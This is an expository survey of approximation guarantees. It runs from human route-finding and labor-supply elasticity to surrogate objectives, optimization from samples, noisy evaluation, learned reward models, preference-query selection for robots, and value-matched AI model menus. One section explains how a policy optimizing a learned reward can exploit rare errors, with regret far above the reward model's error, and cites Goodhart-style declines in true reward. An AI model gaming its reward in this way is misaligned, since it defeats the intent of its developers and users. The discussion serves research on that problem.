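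One example is an experiment in which people heard a tone and saw a pattern. They had to name the tone's pitch aloud and then press a button for the pattern. They earned points for speed and lost points for responding in the wrong order. Because reaction times vary, pressing the button as early as possible would often reverse the order, while waiting too long would earn fewer points. The best delay depends on how much the person's reaction times vary.

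Lewis and colleagues compared two theories of how the mind selects responses. In one, it can select only one response at a time, and in the other it can select two at once. They found the highest-scoring programs under each theory and compared the predicted reaction times with those of people doing two tasks together. Across four experiments, the predictions for the second task had average R² values between 77 and 89 percent, and the one-at-a-time theory was more accurate. Both theories reproduced the well-known slowing when people do two tasks together, which many psychologists had taken as evidence for the one-at-a-time theory.

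In another example, people looked at six four-letter strings and decided whether all were words. The model's program consisted of two thresholds, one for moving the eyes to the next string and one for giving an answer. Lewis and colleagues correctly predicted that people would look at each string for longer when the payments favored accuracy over speed. When the researchers removed the model's delays in seeing and eye movement, its best program matched human behavior less well.

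These predictions depend on the utility function as well as the machine. In a famous reasoning puzzle, people see four cards showing A, K, 7 and 2, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other. The logical answer is A and 2, but in one study 4 percent of people gave that answer and 46 percent chose A and 7.

Oaksford and Chater explained the popular answer by assuming that people seek information and are used to rules about rare properties. Under these assumptions, Lewis and colleagues calculate an expected score of 36.43 for A and 7, and 30.29 for A and 2. If people instead want to verify the rule on these four cards, A and 2 scores 100, but A and 7 scores 99 when the properties are rare. A theory that people come within 1 percent of the best verification score would therefore be consistent with both the logical answer and the most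 common mistake.

Replacing optimal actions with optimal programs doesn't entirely remove this problem, because two programs may achieve almost the same utility and behave differently, just as two solutions may. For the eye-movement task, Lewis and colleagues therefore also report the predictions of nearly optimal programs. Their approach predicts behavior well when most of the good programs for the specified machine behave alike.

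### People on three route problems

Even if approximate optimality doesn't predict choices, it might predict how well people do. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, gave 24 people three route problems that are all NP-hard but differ in how well fast algorithms can approximate them:

- In the shortest-path problem, people looked for the quickest route between two cities that stayed within a travel budget. Algorithms can guarantee any ratio above 1 in a time that grows only polynomially as the ratio gets closer to 1.
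- In the Euclidean tour problem, they looked for the quickest round trip through all the cities, with travel times based on distances in a plane. Algorithms can again guarantee any ratio above 1, but the time may grow much faster with the required precision.
- In the random tour problem, the travel times were unrelated random numbers. If travel times can be arbitrary, no fast algorithm guarantees any constant factor unless P = NP.

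Each person attempted 24 ten-city instances of each problem, building routes by clicking on a map. The researchers scrambled the cities' positions in the Euclidean problem so that nobody could find a good tour by looking at the map. People had 90 seconds per instance and earned up to a dollar for each, depending on how close they came to the optimal value. They submitted a route in time in 94 percent of attempts.

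The table gives the optimal value divided by the value of the submitted route. This is the inverse of the usual ratio for minimization, so 1 is the best possible score.

| Problem | Average score | Optimal routes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path with a budget | 0.87 | 56% | 52 seconds |
| Euclidean tour | 0.83 | 4% | 65 seconds |
| Random tour | 0.69 | 4% | 62 seconds |

The average scores followed the theoretical order. This is surprising, because the theory describes worst cases as instances grow, and every instance here had ten cities. A ten-city tour problem has only 181,440 possible tours, which a computer can check almost instantly. The random travel times also ranged only from 1 to 1,000, so every tour was within a factor of 1,000 of the best. The theorem that rules out a constant factor doesn't apply when travel times are limited to such a range.

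Yadav and colleagues suggest that people use many different strategies, and that a tour chosen at random also does worse on the harder problem. Such tours would score 0.55 on average on the Euclidean problem and 0.37 on the random problem. This explains only part of the difference in human scores, because people closed about 61 percent of the gap between that average and a perfect score on the Euclidean problem, and about 51 percent on the random problem.

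The comparison with the shortest-path problem is less clear, because most of the optimal paths involved only a few cities, while every tour had to include all ten. People may have done better on the shortest-path problem simply because they had fewer decisions to make.

In the experiment, the researchers recorded the submitted routes but didn't report how many links they shared with the optimal ones. Besides the average score, their only measure of quality was whether a route was optimal. People found optimal routes equally often on both kinds of tour, even though the average scores differed greatly. The theory can therefore help predict how much time a traveler will waste without predicting which roads the traveler will take.

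### Small losses and large differences in working hours

Economists face a similar problem when they study how taxes affect work. The *elasticity* of labor supply is the percentage by which people's preferred working hours rise when their after-tax wage rises by 1 percent. Economists estimate it from how people respond to tax changes. But people may not respond fully if changing their hours is difficult or they don't notice the new tax rate, and they may lose little by not responding.

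In *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, Chetty (2012) bounds the elasticity in such cases using the observed response, the size of the wage change, and the loss people tolerate. He measures the loss as a share of earnings, so adding a constant to the utility function doesn't change it.

Let ε be the true elasticity, δ the tolerated loss and Δ the wage change, with all changes measured in logarithms.

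1. If a worker's hours differ from the preferred number by a small fraction x, the loss is about x²/(2ε) of earnings. The wage would have to differ by a fraction x/ε to make those hours optimal, and on average the worker loses half of that difference on each misplaced hour.
2. A worker who tolerates a loss of δ may therefore work any number of hours within about √(2εδ) of the preferred number. As with any smoothly curved objective, the distance grows with the square root of the loss.
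3. The worker may be off in one direction before the wage change and in the other direction after it. Dividing the possible responses by Δ gives

observed elasticity between ε − 2√(2εδ)/Δ and ε + 2√(2εδ)/Δ.

Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, workers tolerate a loss of up to 1 percent of earnings, and their after-tax wage rises by 10 percent. A worker whose preferred week was 40 hours now prefers 42. The tolerated loss allowed any week from 36 to 44 hours before the raise, and allows any week from about 38 to 46 hours after it. The worker may therefore cut up to six hours or add up to ten. The observed elasticity can be anywhere from −1.5 to 2.5, so we can't predict whether the worker will work more or less.

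Economists need to reason in the other direction, from an observed elasticity e to the true one. Solving the same relation for ε gives the bounds

e + (4δ/Δ²) × (1 ± √(1 + eΔ²/(2δ))).

If workers don't change their hours after a raise of about 20 percent, and tolerate a loss of 1 percent, the true elasticity could be anywhere from 0 to 2. In a supplement to the paper, Chetty shows that the bounds also hold when higher income itself changes how much people want to work, if we interpret the elasticity as the response to the wage with this income effect removed.

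Larger wage changes are more informative. In the example with a true elasticity of 0.5, a change five times as large narrows the range of observed elasticities to between 0.1 and 0.9. Most of the tax changes economists have used are too small to narrow the range this much. Chetty finds that ignoring them would typically cost a worker less than 1 percent of earnings, so small frictions can explain why different studies reached such different estimates. Chetty combines existing studies, allows for frictions, and estimates an elasticity of 0.33 for the hours of people who work and 0.25 for the decision whether to work.

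## Does the guarantee survive when the system optimizes a surrogate objective?

We can't predict anything from a guarantee without also knowing which function the system optimizes. Many systems optimize a *surrogate objective* because the true objective may be unknown, slow to evaluate or hard to optimize. An algorithm may then guarantee 63 percent of the best surrogate value, but that guarantee alone doesn't bound the value of the true objective.

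### A surrogate that is close everywhere

Let f be the true objective and g the surrogate. Suppose g never overrates a solution, and never underrates one by more than a factor α. For every feasible solution S, then,

f(S)/α ≤ g(S) ≤ f(S).

Suppose the system returns a solution S that achieves at least a fraction β of the best surrogate value, and let O be the best solution under f.

1. Since g doesn't overrate S, f(S) ≥ g(S).
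2. The best surrogate value is at least g(O), so g(S) ≥ β × g(O).
3. Since g underrates O by at most a factor α, g(O) ≥ f(O)/α.

Together, these give f(S) ≥ (β/α) × f(O). With α = 2 and β = 0.632, the system achieves at least 0.316 of the best true value. A better optimizer can raise β to 1, but this raises the guarantee only to one half.

Multiplying the surrogate g by a positive constant doesn't change which solutions score highest, so we can scale g down if it overrates solutions. If g is always between 0.9 and 1.2 times the true objective f, then α is 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33.

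The bound limits the loss in value, but the surrogate can still change every choice. If the ten clinics in one town are worth 1 each and the ten in another are worth 0.99 each, a surrogate that swaps the two values is within about 1 percent of the truth on every selection, yet maximizing it selects the ten clinics worth 0.99. The value bound would limit the choices only if f had a further property, such as approximation stability at the combined factor α/β.

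The proof requires only that g not underrate O or overrate S by more than the bound allows. But we don't know S in advance, and an optimizer looks for solutions with high surrogate values, which overrated solutions tend to have. To be safe, we need the bound to hold for every solution, including those that only an optimizer would find.

Suppose g equals f on all but one of the 17 trillion ways to place ten sensors among 100 sites. The sensors in the exception watch only ten junctions, but g has its highest value there. A test on a million random selections would have about a one in 17 million chance of including the exception, while an exact maximizer of g would always return it.

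### Choosing which role models to reveal

Sometimes we can design a surrogate for which the bound provably holds. *Revealing Positive and Negative Role Models to Help People Make Good Decisions* (Blum, Naggita and colleagues, 2026) considers a school that wants to maximize the expected number of students who emulate a good role model. Each student knows several possible role models but can't tell which are good. The school can tell, and it can reveal whether each of K role models is good or bad. A student who learns that someone is a good role model emulates that person. Otherwise, the student avoids the ones revealed as bad and picks at random from the rest.

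This objective isn't submodular. A student choosing at random among one good and two bad role models has a 1/3 chance of picking the good one. Identifying one of the bad ones to the student raises the chance to 1/2, and identifying the other raises it to 1, so the second revelation adds three times as much as the first.

Greedy can therefore do badly. Suppose each of 100 students knows a different good role model, they all know the same 11 bad ones, and the school can reveal 11 people. If it reveals all the bad ones, every student chooses well. But revealing the first bad one adds only 0.76 to the expected number of students who choose well, while revealing a good one adds 0.92. So greedy reveals 11 good role models, and about 18 students choose well on average. With 10,000 students, 101 shared bad role models and 101 revelations, greedy achieves about 2 percent of the optimum.

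Blum and colleagues use a surrogate that counts each bad role model revealed to a student as adding only as much as the first one did. This surrogate is submodular. If no student knows more than c bad role models, its gain over revealing nothing is never more than the true gain and never less than 1/c of it. The transfer proof then applies with α = c. Running greedy on the surrogate, which Blum and colleagues call *proxy-greedy*, achieves at least

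(1 − 1/e)/c

of the best possible gain. For c = 2, this is again 0.316. For the 100 students with 11 bad role models in common, it is less than 6 percent, and proxy-greedy reveals the same 11 good role models as ordinary greedy.

The guarantee has to be about the gain over revealing nothing, because the total is already above zero before the school reveals anything. If c = 2, every student who knows a good role model already has at least a 1/3 chance of choosing well, so a guarantee of 0.316 of the best total would be less than the school achieves by revealing nothing.

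In a small example, four students each know a different good role model, and all of them know the same two bad ones. The school can reveal two people. If it reveals both bad ones, all four students choose well. If it reveals two good ones, an average of 2.67 students do. The surrogate scores both plans at 2.67, so tie-breaking determines which one proxy-greedy picks. The worse plan has exactly half the gain of the better one, which is the largest loss the transfer proof allows for an exact maximizer with α = 2.

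*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) treats this problem as part of a wider study of how to help people improve, including when AI systems evaluate them. In experiments on networks built from four real data sets, Blum and colleagues found that the ordinary greedy algorithm often achieved the highest possible welfare when people had many connections. Instances where it performs poorly may therefore be uncommon.

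### Learning the surrogate from examples

If nobody can write down a suitable surrogate, a system can try to learn one from past cases. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, define a standard for success. The learner receives a reasonable number of random sets from some distribution, along with their true values, and outputs a function g. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, g must satisfy

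g(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ α × g(S)

for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the sets in that distribution. They call this *PMAC learning*, for "probably mostly approximately correct", where δ, ε and α correspond to the first three words. The older standard of PAC learning is the special case α = 1, in which the predictions on most sets must be exact.

The transfer proof uses the same inequality, but here it may fail on a fraction ε of the sets. These failures are harmless if we want to predict the values of more sets from the same distribution, but they may matter if we want to find the best set.

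General submodular functions are hard to learn even by this standard. Balcan and Harvey give an algorithm for monotone ones with α of about √n, where n is the number of items, and prove that no algorithm can do better than about n^(1/3) on every distribution. Coverage functions are much easier, since a learner can bring α as close to 1 as we like. Greedy also guarantees 63 percent of the optimal value on them if it can evaluate any set it chooses. So we might expect to do well by learning a coverage function from samples and then running greedy on it.

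*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves that this method can fail, as can every other method of using the samples. A simplified version of the paper's construction shows why.

Suppose a utility can afford 100 sensors and has ten districts with 100 candidate sites each. In one district, each site covers ten junctions that no other site covers. In each of the other nine, all 100 sites cover the same ten junctions in that district. The utility has records of many past projects, but none placed more than one sensor in a district, so every sensor added ten junctions. The obvious surrogate is ten junctions per sensor, which is exactly right for every past project and for every future project that also places at most one sensor per district.

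For 100 sensors, this surrogate predicts 1,000 watched junctions wherever the sensors go. That is correct if the utility puts them all in the good district, but if it puts them all in another district, they watch ten junctions in total, or 1 percent of the optimum. A better algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because the records don't show which district is the good one. If each district is equally likely to be good, any placement watches at most 190 junctions on average.

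The full proof has to work for samples from any distribution, including samples with many items from the same group. Balkanski and colleagues randomly divide the items into *masking* items and groups, one of which is good.

- A small sample almost certainly has very few items from any one group. The researchers choose the overlaps so that a few good items cover exactly as much as a few bad ones.
- A large sample almost certainly has enough masking items to cover everything by themselves, which hides any difference between good and bad items.

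In both cases, the sample's value is the same whichever group is good, so an algorithm may be able to identify the groups but can't tell which one to choose. Choosing masking items doesn't help either, because a feasible number of them covers only a small part of the total.

As n grows, the best fraction of the optimum that any algorithm can guarantee shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/5), even with unlimited computing time. If the number of points to cover is polynomial in n, the proven limit shrinks more slowly but still rules out any constant-factor guarantee. The result covers only algorithms that receive samples passively, so it doesn't apply to a system that can choose what to evaluate.

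### Minimizing from samples is no easier

*Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, by Balkanski and Singer, shows a similar barrier for minimizing a submodular function without constraints. That problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the trouble probably doesn't come from the NP-hardness of maximizing a coverage function.

Their simplest example has n items, of which √n are special. Let n be 10,000, so that 100 items are special. If a set S lacks any special item, its value is

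1/2 + |S|/(2n).

If S contains all 100 special items, its value is b/(2n), where b is the number of ordinary items in S. The minimum is 0, when S contains only the special items.

If a coin flip decides whether each item goes into a set, the set contains all the special items with probability 2^(−100). So in practice every sample will fit the first formula, and a learner will conclude that the formula is always right. The formula is lowest for the empty set, whose true value is 1/2. The set of all 10,000 items includes the special ones, but the ordinary items bring its value back up to 0.495.

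With masking items, Balkanski and Singer extend the result to every distribution. They construct functions with values between 0 and 1 that a learner can predict accurately on average, although no algorithm can use a reasonable number of samples to guarantee a value much less than 1/2 above the minimum. (They measure the difference instead of the ratio because the minimum may be zero.)

We can achieve an average error of at most 1/2 without any data by flipping a fair coin to choose between the empty set and the set N of all items. Submodularity implies that f(∅) + f(N) ≤ f(S) + f(N∖S) for every S. If S minimizes f, the right side is at most the minimum plus 1, so the coin flip's average value is at most 1/2 above the minimum.

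### How accurate is accurate enough?

Balkanski and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm keeps its 63 percent guarantee, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of candidates n grows, if the learned function is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² of the true one on every set. For 100 candidates, this condition allows an error of up to 0.01 percent.

This condition seems far stricter than the transfer proof requires, since an error of 1 percent on every set makes α only about 1.02. The difficulty is with β, because a surrogate that is close to a submodular function may not be submodular itself, and may then be very hard to maximize. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024) studies surrogates that are within a factor of 1 ± ε of a submodular function on every set. If ε is greater than n^(−1/2), which is 1 percent for n = 10,000 candidates, algorithms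 may need exponentially many evaluations. If ε is below 1/k, where k is the number of items to choose, some algorithms have constant-factor guarantees. This limit makes sense because the average item in a selection contributes about 1/k of its value, so larger errors can hide the differences between good and bad items.

Low curvature also helps. If each item keeps at least half of its stand-alone value whatever else we choose, and the samples include each item independently, we can estimate an item's usual contribution by comparing samples with and without it. Choosing the k items with the highest estimates guarantees about 25 percent of the optimum. Balkanski and colleagues report that later work raised this guarantee to 40 percent and proved that no algorithm can do better from samples. At the same curvature, greedy guarantees 78.7 percent if it can evaluate any set.

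Accuracy on every set is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose a set is worth only as much as its best item. If an item always appears with better ones in the samples, we can't learn its value, so we can't learn the function everywhere. But we don't need that item, and Balkanski and colleagues show that samples are enough to find an optimal set.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes *algorithm-dependent learnability*, a condition that requires the surrogate to be accurate only on the solutions the algorithm evaluates while optimizing it. To place ten sensors among 100 sites, for example, the greedy algorithm evaluates 955 of the trillions of possible selections.

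If the surrogate is within a factor of 1 ± η on those selections, and the true objective is monotone and submodular, greedy achieves at least the following fraction of the optimum, where ρ = (1 − η)/(1 + η):

(ρ/k) / (1 − ρ(1 − 1/k)) × [1 − ρ^k × (1 − 1/k)^k].

| Error on evaluated selections | Guarantee for 10 items | Guarantee for 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.634 |
| 1 percent | 0.594 | 0.315 |
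| 10 percent | 0.296 | 0.043 |

Greedy makes a new comparison in each round, so the same error does more damage when there are more items to choose. This argument needs accurate values only for the comparisons that determine greedy's choices, whereas the transfer proof needs an accurate value for the optimal selection, which greedy may never evaluate. Qian and colleagues prove similar results for a local search and for gradient descent on convex functions, where the surrogate's slope has to be accurate along the path.

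The condition is hard to check in advance because the path depends on the surrogate. In the example with ten districts, greedy would soon consider a second sensor in the same district, a case the records don't cover. Qian and colleagues also present a practical method that builds plausible improvement paths from existing data and trains a model to continue them. Its average rank was 3.1 among 25 methods on five standard design tasks. They describe the theorem as motivation for the method, not as a proof that it works.

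They also review two other ways around the impossibility result. One is to collect more informative samples. If the utility recorded which junctions each project watched, and not just how many, it would see that sensors in nine of the districts always watch the same ten junctions. With such data, and some assumptions about the distribution, an algorithm can guarantee a constant factor. The other is to compare the algorithm's solution only with solutions drawn from the same distribution as the samples. This is possible for a class of functions exactly when the class is PMAC learnable. So a surrogate that is accurate on most typical solutions is enough for choosing well among typical solutions, but not for finding the best solution overall.

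### Which noise can we average away?

A system may be able to evaluate any solution and still get inaccurate answers. If each evaluation has a fresh random error that is zero on average, the system can repeat the evaluation and average the results.

Repeating a query doesn't help if the noise is *persistent*, meaning that the same set always returns the same wrong value. Greedy can then lose its guarantee completely. But *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* (Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how to restore it if the noisy values are right on average and their errors are independent between different sets.

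The method averages over similar sets. To estimate the value of a selection S, it reserves a small group of other items, adds different combinations of them to S, and takes the mean of the noisy values. Each combination produces a different set with its own error, so the errors largely cancel. The mean is itself a surrogate, because it estimates the value of S with a few random items added. This surrogate remains submodular, and its maximum is close to the true one as long as the reserved items use only a small part of the budget.

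Any algorithm that tolerates small errors can then run on these means, and the loss in its ratio shrinks to zero as the problem grows. For monotone functions with a limit on the number of items, Bhawalkar and colleagues obtain a ratio of 1 − 1/e, which is the best possible even without noise.

They also simulated an unconstrained problem with 50 items and random errors of about 30 percent. They used *double greedy*, an algorithm that considers each item once and randomly decides whether to keep it, with probabilities that depend on the gains from keeping or dropping it.

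| Method | Average share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Double greedy with exact values | 94% |
| Double greedy with noisy values | 60% |
| A random half of the items | 55% |
| Double greedy with means of 50 noisy values | 67% |
| Double greedy with means of 200 noisy values | 74% |

Using the noisy values directly was only slightly better than choosing at random. Averaging helped considerably but recovered less than half of the loss.

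Averaging doesn't work if similar sets share the same error. Suppose an evaluator overrates every selection that includes site A by 20 percent. All the sets we would average to judge such a selection also include site A, so the mean is also 20 percent too high. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016) proves that no algorithm can succeed if the correlation between different sets' errors is unrestricted, even if the errors vary only within an arbitrarily narrow range. But a modified averaging method still comes arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e if only sets that differ in at most d items can have related errors and k is much larger than d².

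### Low error and high regret in learned rewards

A reward model is a learned surrogate for human judgments, and its errors are likely to be correlated. If the judges slightly favored long answers, the model will probably overrate long answers in general.

Since a reward model has no natural zero, we need an additive version of the transfer proof. Suppose the learned reward is within η of the true reward for every possible answer to a prompt. Then the answer with the highest learned reward has a *regret* of at most 2η, meaning its true reward is at most 2η below the best. The bound is 2η because the learned reward may be up to η too high for the chosen answer and up to η too low for the best one.

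Developers, however, usually measure the average error on a set of data. Suppose this average is ε, and every possible answer makes up at least a share p of the data. The errors on the chosen answer and the best answer, each multiplied by its share, can't add up to more than ε. The two errors themselves therefore add up to at most ε/p, which gives

regret ≤ ε/p.

With four equally common answers and an average error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.04. So a low average error is enough to keep regret low if the data cover every option well. But there are 10^80 possible sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so p, the probability of the rarest option, is at most 10^(−80), and no achievable error would make this bound useful.

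Without such coverage, the average error can be tiny while the regret is as large as possible. Suppose true rewards range from 0 to 1, and an answer worth 0 makes up one millionth of the data. A reward model that scores this answer slightly above 1 and every other answer correctly has an average error of about one millionth. A system that maximizes the learned reward will choose this answer, and its regret is 1 if the best answer is worth 1.

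The same thing can happen when a policy takes many actions in a row. If a bad policy's situations and actions are rare in the data, a reward model can give the highest possible reward to everything the policy does, be right about everything else, and still have a small average error. The bad policy is then optimal under the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues study this *error–regret mismatch* in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

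McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers often judge a learned reward by the final performance of the agent trained alongside it. When they used learned rewards to train new policies from scratch, the new policies could fail. This is what we would expect if a reward model is accurate mainly in the situations the original agent encountered, because training a new policy may lead it into different ones.

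More optimization can also make the outcome worse. A higher β always improves the guarantee if the surrogate is close to the true objective everywhere, but if it is close only on average, a stronger optimizer may get further into the region where the surrogate is wrong. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimizing an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often lowers the true reward. The paper presents an early-stopping rule that provably avoids this decline, along with bounds on the remaining regret.

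## What do these guarantees deliver when an AI learns or serves human preferences?

A learned reward is least reliable where data are scarce, so letting a system choose its own data should help. In the late 2010s, robotics researchers wanted robots to learn a person's preferences from as few questions as possible. They used the greedy guarantee for submodular functions to argue that their robots asked good questions.

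### A perfect score for useless questions

Suppose a self-driving car shows its owner two videos of possible maneuvers and asks which is better. The car models the owner's reward for a maneuver as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The weights are unknown, so the car starts by assigning a probability to each of many hypotheses about them. After each answer, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that the owner would give that answer if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

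In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose each question to maximize the expected *volume removed*, which is the total probability lost before the rescaling. This objective has diminishing returns even when the car chooses later questions based on earlier answers, a property called *adaptive submodularity*. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) explains that, as a result, a car that picks the best next question each time, without planning ahead, removes on average at least 63 percent as much volume as the best possible strategy.

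But Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with identical options is a global optimum of this objective. If the car expects the owner to choose option q with probability p_q, the hypotheses keep a total probability of p_q after that answer. The expected volume removed is therefore

1 − Σ p_q²,

which is highest when all the options are equally likely. With two options, the maximum is 1/2.

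Now suppose the two videos are the same. The owner picks either one with probability 1/2, whatever the true weights are, so every hypothesis loses half its probability. The volume removed is 1/2, the maximum. Rescaling then returns every hypothesis to its previous probability, so the car learns nothing.

If the car asks this question 15 times, it removes 1 − 2^(−15), or 99.997 percent, of the original volume. No set of 15 two-option questions can remove more on average, so the car's approximation ratio is 1.

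A very useful question can have the same score. Suppose half of the probability is on hypotheses under which the owner certainly prefers the first video, and half is on hypotheses under which the owner certainly prefers the second. Either answer rules out one of these halves, so it again removes a volume of 1/2.

A question can be useless even if its options aren't identical. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that knows only that its owner's preferred merging speed is between 20 and 30 mph. The car might ask whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better, which splits the range in half, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes several alternatives to volume removal, partly because volume removal often produces very similar options.

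Volume removal nevertheless worked fairly well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the optimization is so hard that solvers stop at local optima, which may be more informative than the global optimum. A better optimizer could therefore have made the robot learn less.

### Asking for information instead

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with *information gain*, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the weights. For a question Q with answer q and weights ω, it equals

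H(q | Q) − average over ω of H(q | ω, Q),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering. If the options are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the robot has no idea which option the person prefers but the person is certain, the gain is 1 bit. If the person would choose the preferred option only 90 percent of the time, it is 0.53 bits.

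The researchers compared the two objectives on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into baskets, with 100 simulated people who had randomly chosen weights. Information gain brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones with fewer questions on all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers.

The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the best trajectory under the reward learned from information-gain questions to the best one under the other learned reward. Of these tests, only the last comparison measures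 whether the robot ended up behaving as people wanted.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a robot choosing questions greedily obtains at least 63 percent as much information as the best set of questions of the same size, and at least 95 percent if it asks three times as many. But the proof treats the questions as a set, while a robot normally chooses each question after hearing the previous answers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) notes that no guarantee is known for this adaptive policy.

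The difficulty is that an answer can make a later question more valuable. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a 90 percent probability to a customer wanting the shortest route, 5 percent to a northern detour, and 5 percent to a southern detour. Asking whether the customer wants the northern detour gives the robot 0.29 bits of information on average. If the customer has already ruled out the shortest route, the same question gives it one bit.

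This also affects a rule that Bıyık and colleagues present as optimal, under which the robot stops asking once no single question is worth its cost. Suppose each question costs 0.5 bits and the robot can ask about either the shortest route or the northern detour. Asking about the shortest route gains only 0.47 bits, so the robot stops. But it could ask that question and then ask about the northern detour only if the answer is no. This plan gains an average of 0.57 bits, which is more than its average cost of 0.55 bits.

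The robot may not need to know the exact weights, because many sets of weights lead to the same best route. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* therefore groups weights by the route they produce and has the robot ask questions that distinguish between routes. Two nearly equal sets of weights can also lead to different routes, so an accurate estimate of the weights doesn't always determine the route.

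These methods suit robots with a few known features and one user. Language models have a practically unlimited range of possible answers and many users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods developers use instead. The standard one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model to score well on a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Newer personalized methods describe each user with a few numbers, estimated from a handful of that user's comparisons.

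### Choosing a small menu of AI models

Knowing exactly what a person wants is of little use if no available model behaves that way. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the values of 1,649 US adults with those of 23 AI models from six families. It describes each model's "constitution" by the weight the model gives to safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity.

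People and models faced the same ten dilemmas, one for each pair of values. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and wants help with a resignation letter. The helpful option is to talk through the user's finances first, and the option that respects autonomy is to write the letter as requested. Each dilemma appeared twice with the options in opposite orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. A profile is the share of counted choices that favored each value.

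If a user gives value k a weight of π_k and a model gives it α_k, the user's welfare from that model is

Σ π_k × α_k.

Under this formula, the best model for any user is a *pure type*, which puts all its weight on the user's top value. The user's *regret* is how much worse the best model on the menu is for them than that pure type. The researchers assume that every user gets the best model on the menu for them. They group users by top value and report the average regret for all users and for the worst-off group.

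| Menu | Average regret | Worst group's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 23 existing models | 0.140 | 0.201 |
| Honesty, autonomy | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Autonomy, equity | 0.102 | 0.152 |
| Safety, honesty, autonomy | 0.032 | 0.215 |
| Best three types for the worst group | 0.045 | 0.093 |

The menu with only honesty and autonomy has 47 percent less average regret than all 23 existing models together, but it does badly for the 7.6 percent of users who put equity first. Replacing honesty with equity cuts the worst-off group's regret by more than a third but raises average regret.

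The same conflict arises when pure types are added to the existing models one at a time. If each addition minimizes average regret, three additions reduce average regret by 81 percent but the worst group's regret by only 17 percent. If each addition minimizes the worst group's regret, three additions reduce the worst group's regret by 64 percent and average regret by 74 percent.

For a menu S of pure types, total welfare is the sum over all users of the largest weight each user gives any value in S. This function is monotone and submodular, so greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best total for any menu size. The guarantee is unnecessary here because five values allow only 32 menus of pure types, including the empty one, and a computer can check them all instantly. It is also weak, because the 23 existing models already achieve 63 percent of the attainable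 welfare, and so does honesty alone.

The guarantee doesn't cover the worst-off group's regret, because adding values to the menu doesn't have diminishing returns for that regret. Suppose two groups each have a regret of 0.2, one because the menu lacks honesty and the other because it lacks equity. Adding only one of these values leaves the worst-off group's regret at 0.2, while adding both reduces it to zero.

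### From modeled welfare to a model's conduct

The welfare formula can, questionably, score a model that puts all its weight on one value above a model that matches the user exactly. Suppose a user's weights are 0.30 for safety and 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 for the other values. A model with the same weights gives this user a welfare of 0.225, while a model that puts all its weight on safety gives 0.30. When Mitic and colleagues instead measured how closely a model's profile matches the user's, the best small menu consisted of three mixed profiles.

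The pure types also have an advantage over the real models because the calculation gives each pure type a weight of 1 on its own value. Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, so a model that chose honesty at every opportunity and always answered consistently would have a measured honesty weight of 0.4. Inconsistent answers to the other dilemmas could raise this somewhat. The existing model with the most weight on safety has 0.394, close to the 0.4 limit for consistent models.

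This matters for the 47 percent gain. Suppose a user gives honesty a weight of 0.35. A pure honesty type would give this user a welfare of 0.35. A model that always chose honesty in the test and divided its other choices evenly would give 0.24, leaving a regret of 0.11. With the existing models, users who put honesty first have an average regret of 0.137, so most of that regret would remain.

Even a correct profile wouldn't determine what a model does in a particular situation. Mitic and colleagues separated the autonomy dilemmas by how much was at stake. The oldest DeepSeek model in their study chose autonomy in none of its 35 consistent high-stakes answers and 18 of its 27 consistent low-stakes ones. The oldest Gemini model chose it in 13 of 37 high-stakes answers and 10 of 35 low-stakes ones. The two models chose autonomy about equally often overall (29 and 32 percent of the time), but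 they would have responded very differently to a user with a dangerous request.

The study also tested only the models' default behavior, which users can change with instructions. The welfare guarantee therefore applies to a model of how users value profiles and does not limit how a deployed system answers a given request.

### One policy for people who disagree

A developer may want a single model that serves everyone reasonably well. If we knew how much each person values each answer, we could choose the answers with the highest average utility. But comparison data show only which of two answers a person prefers.

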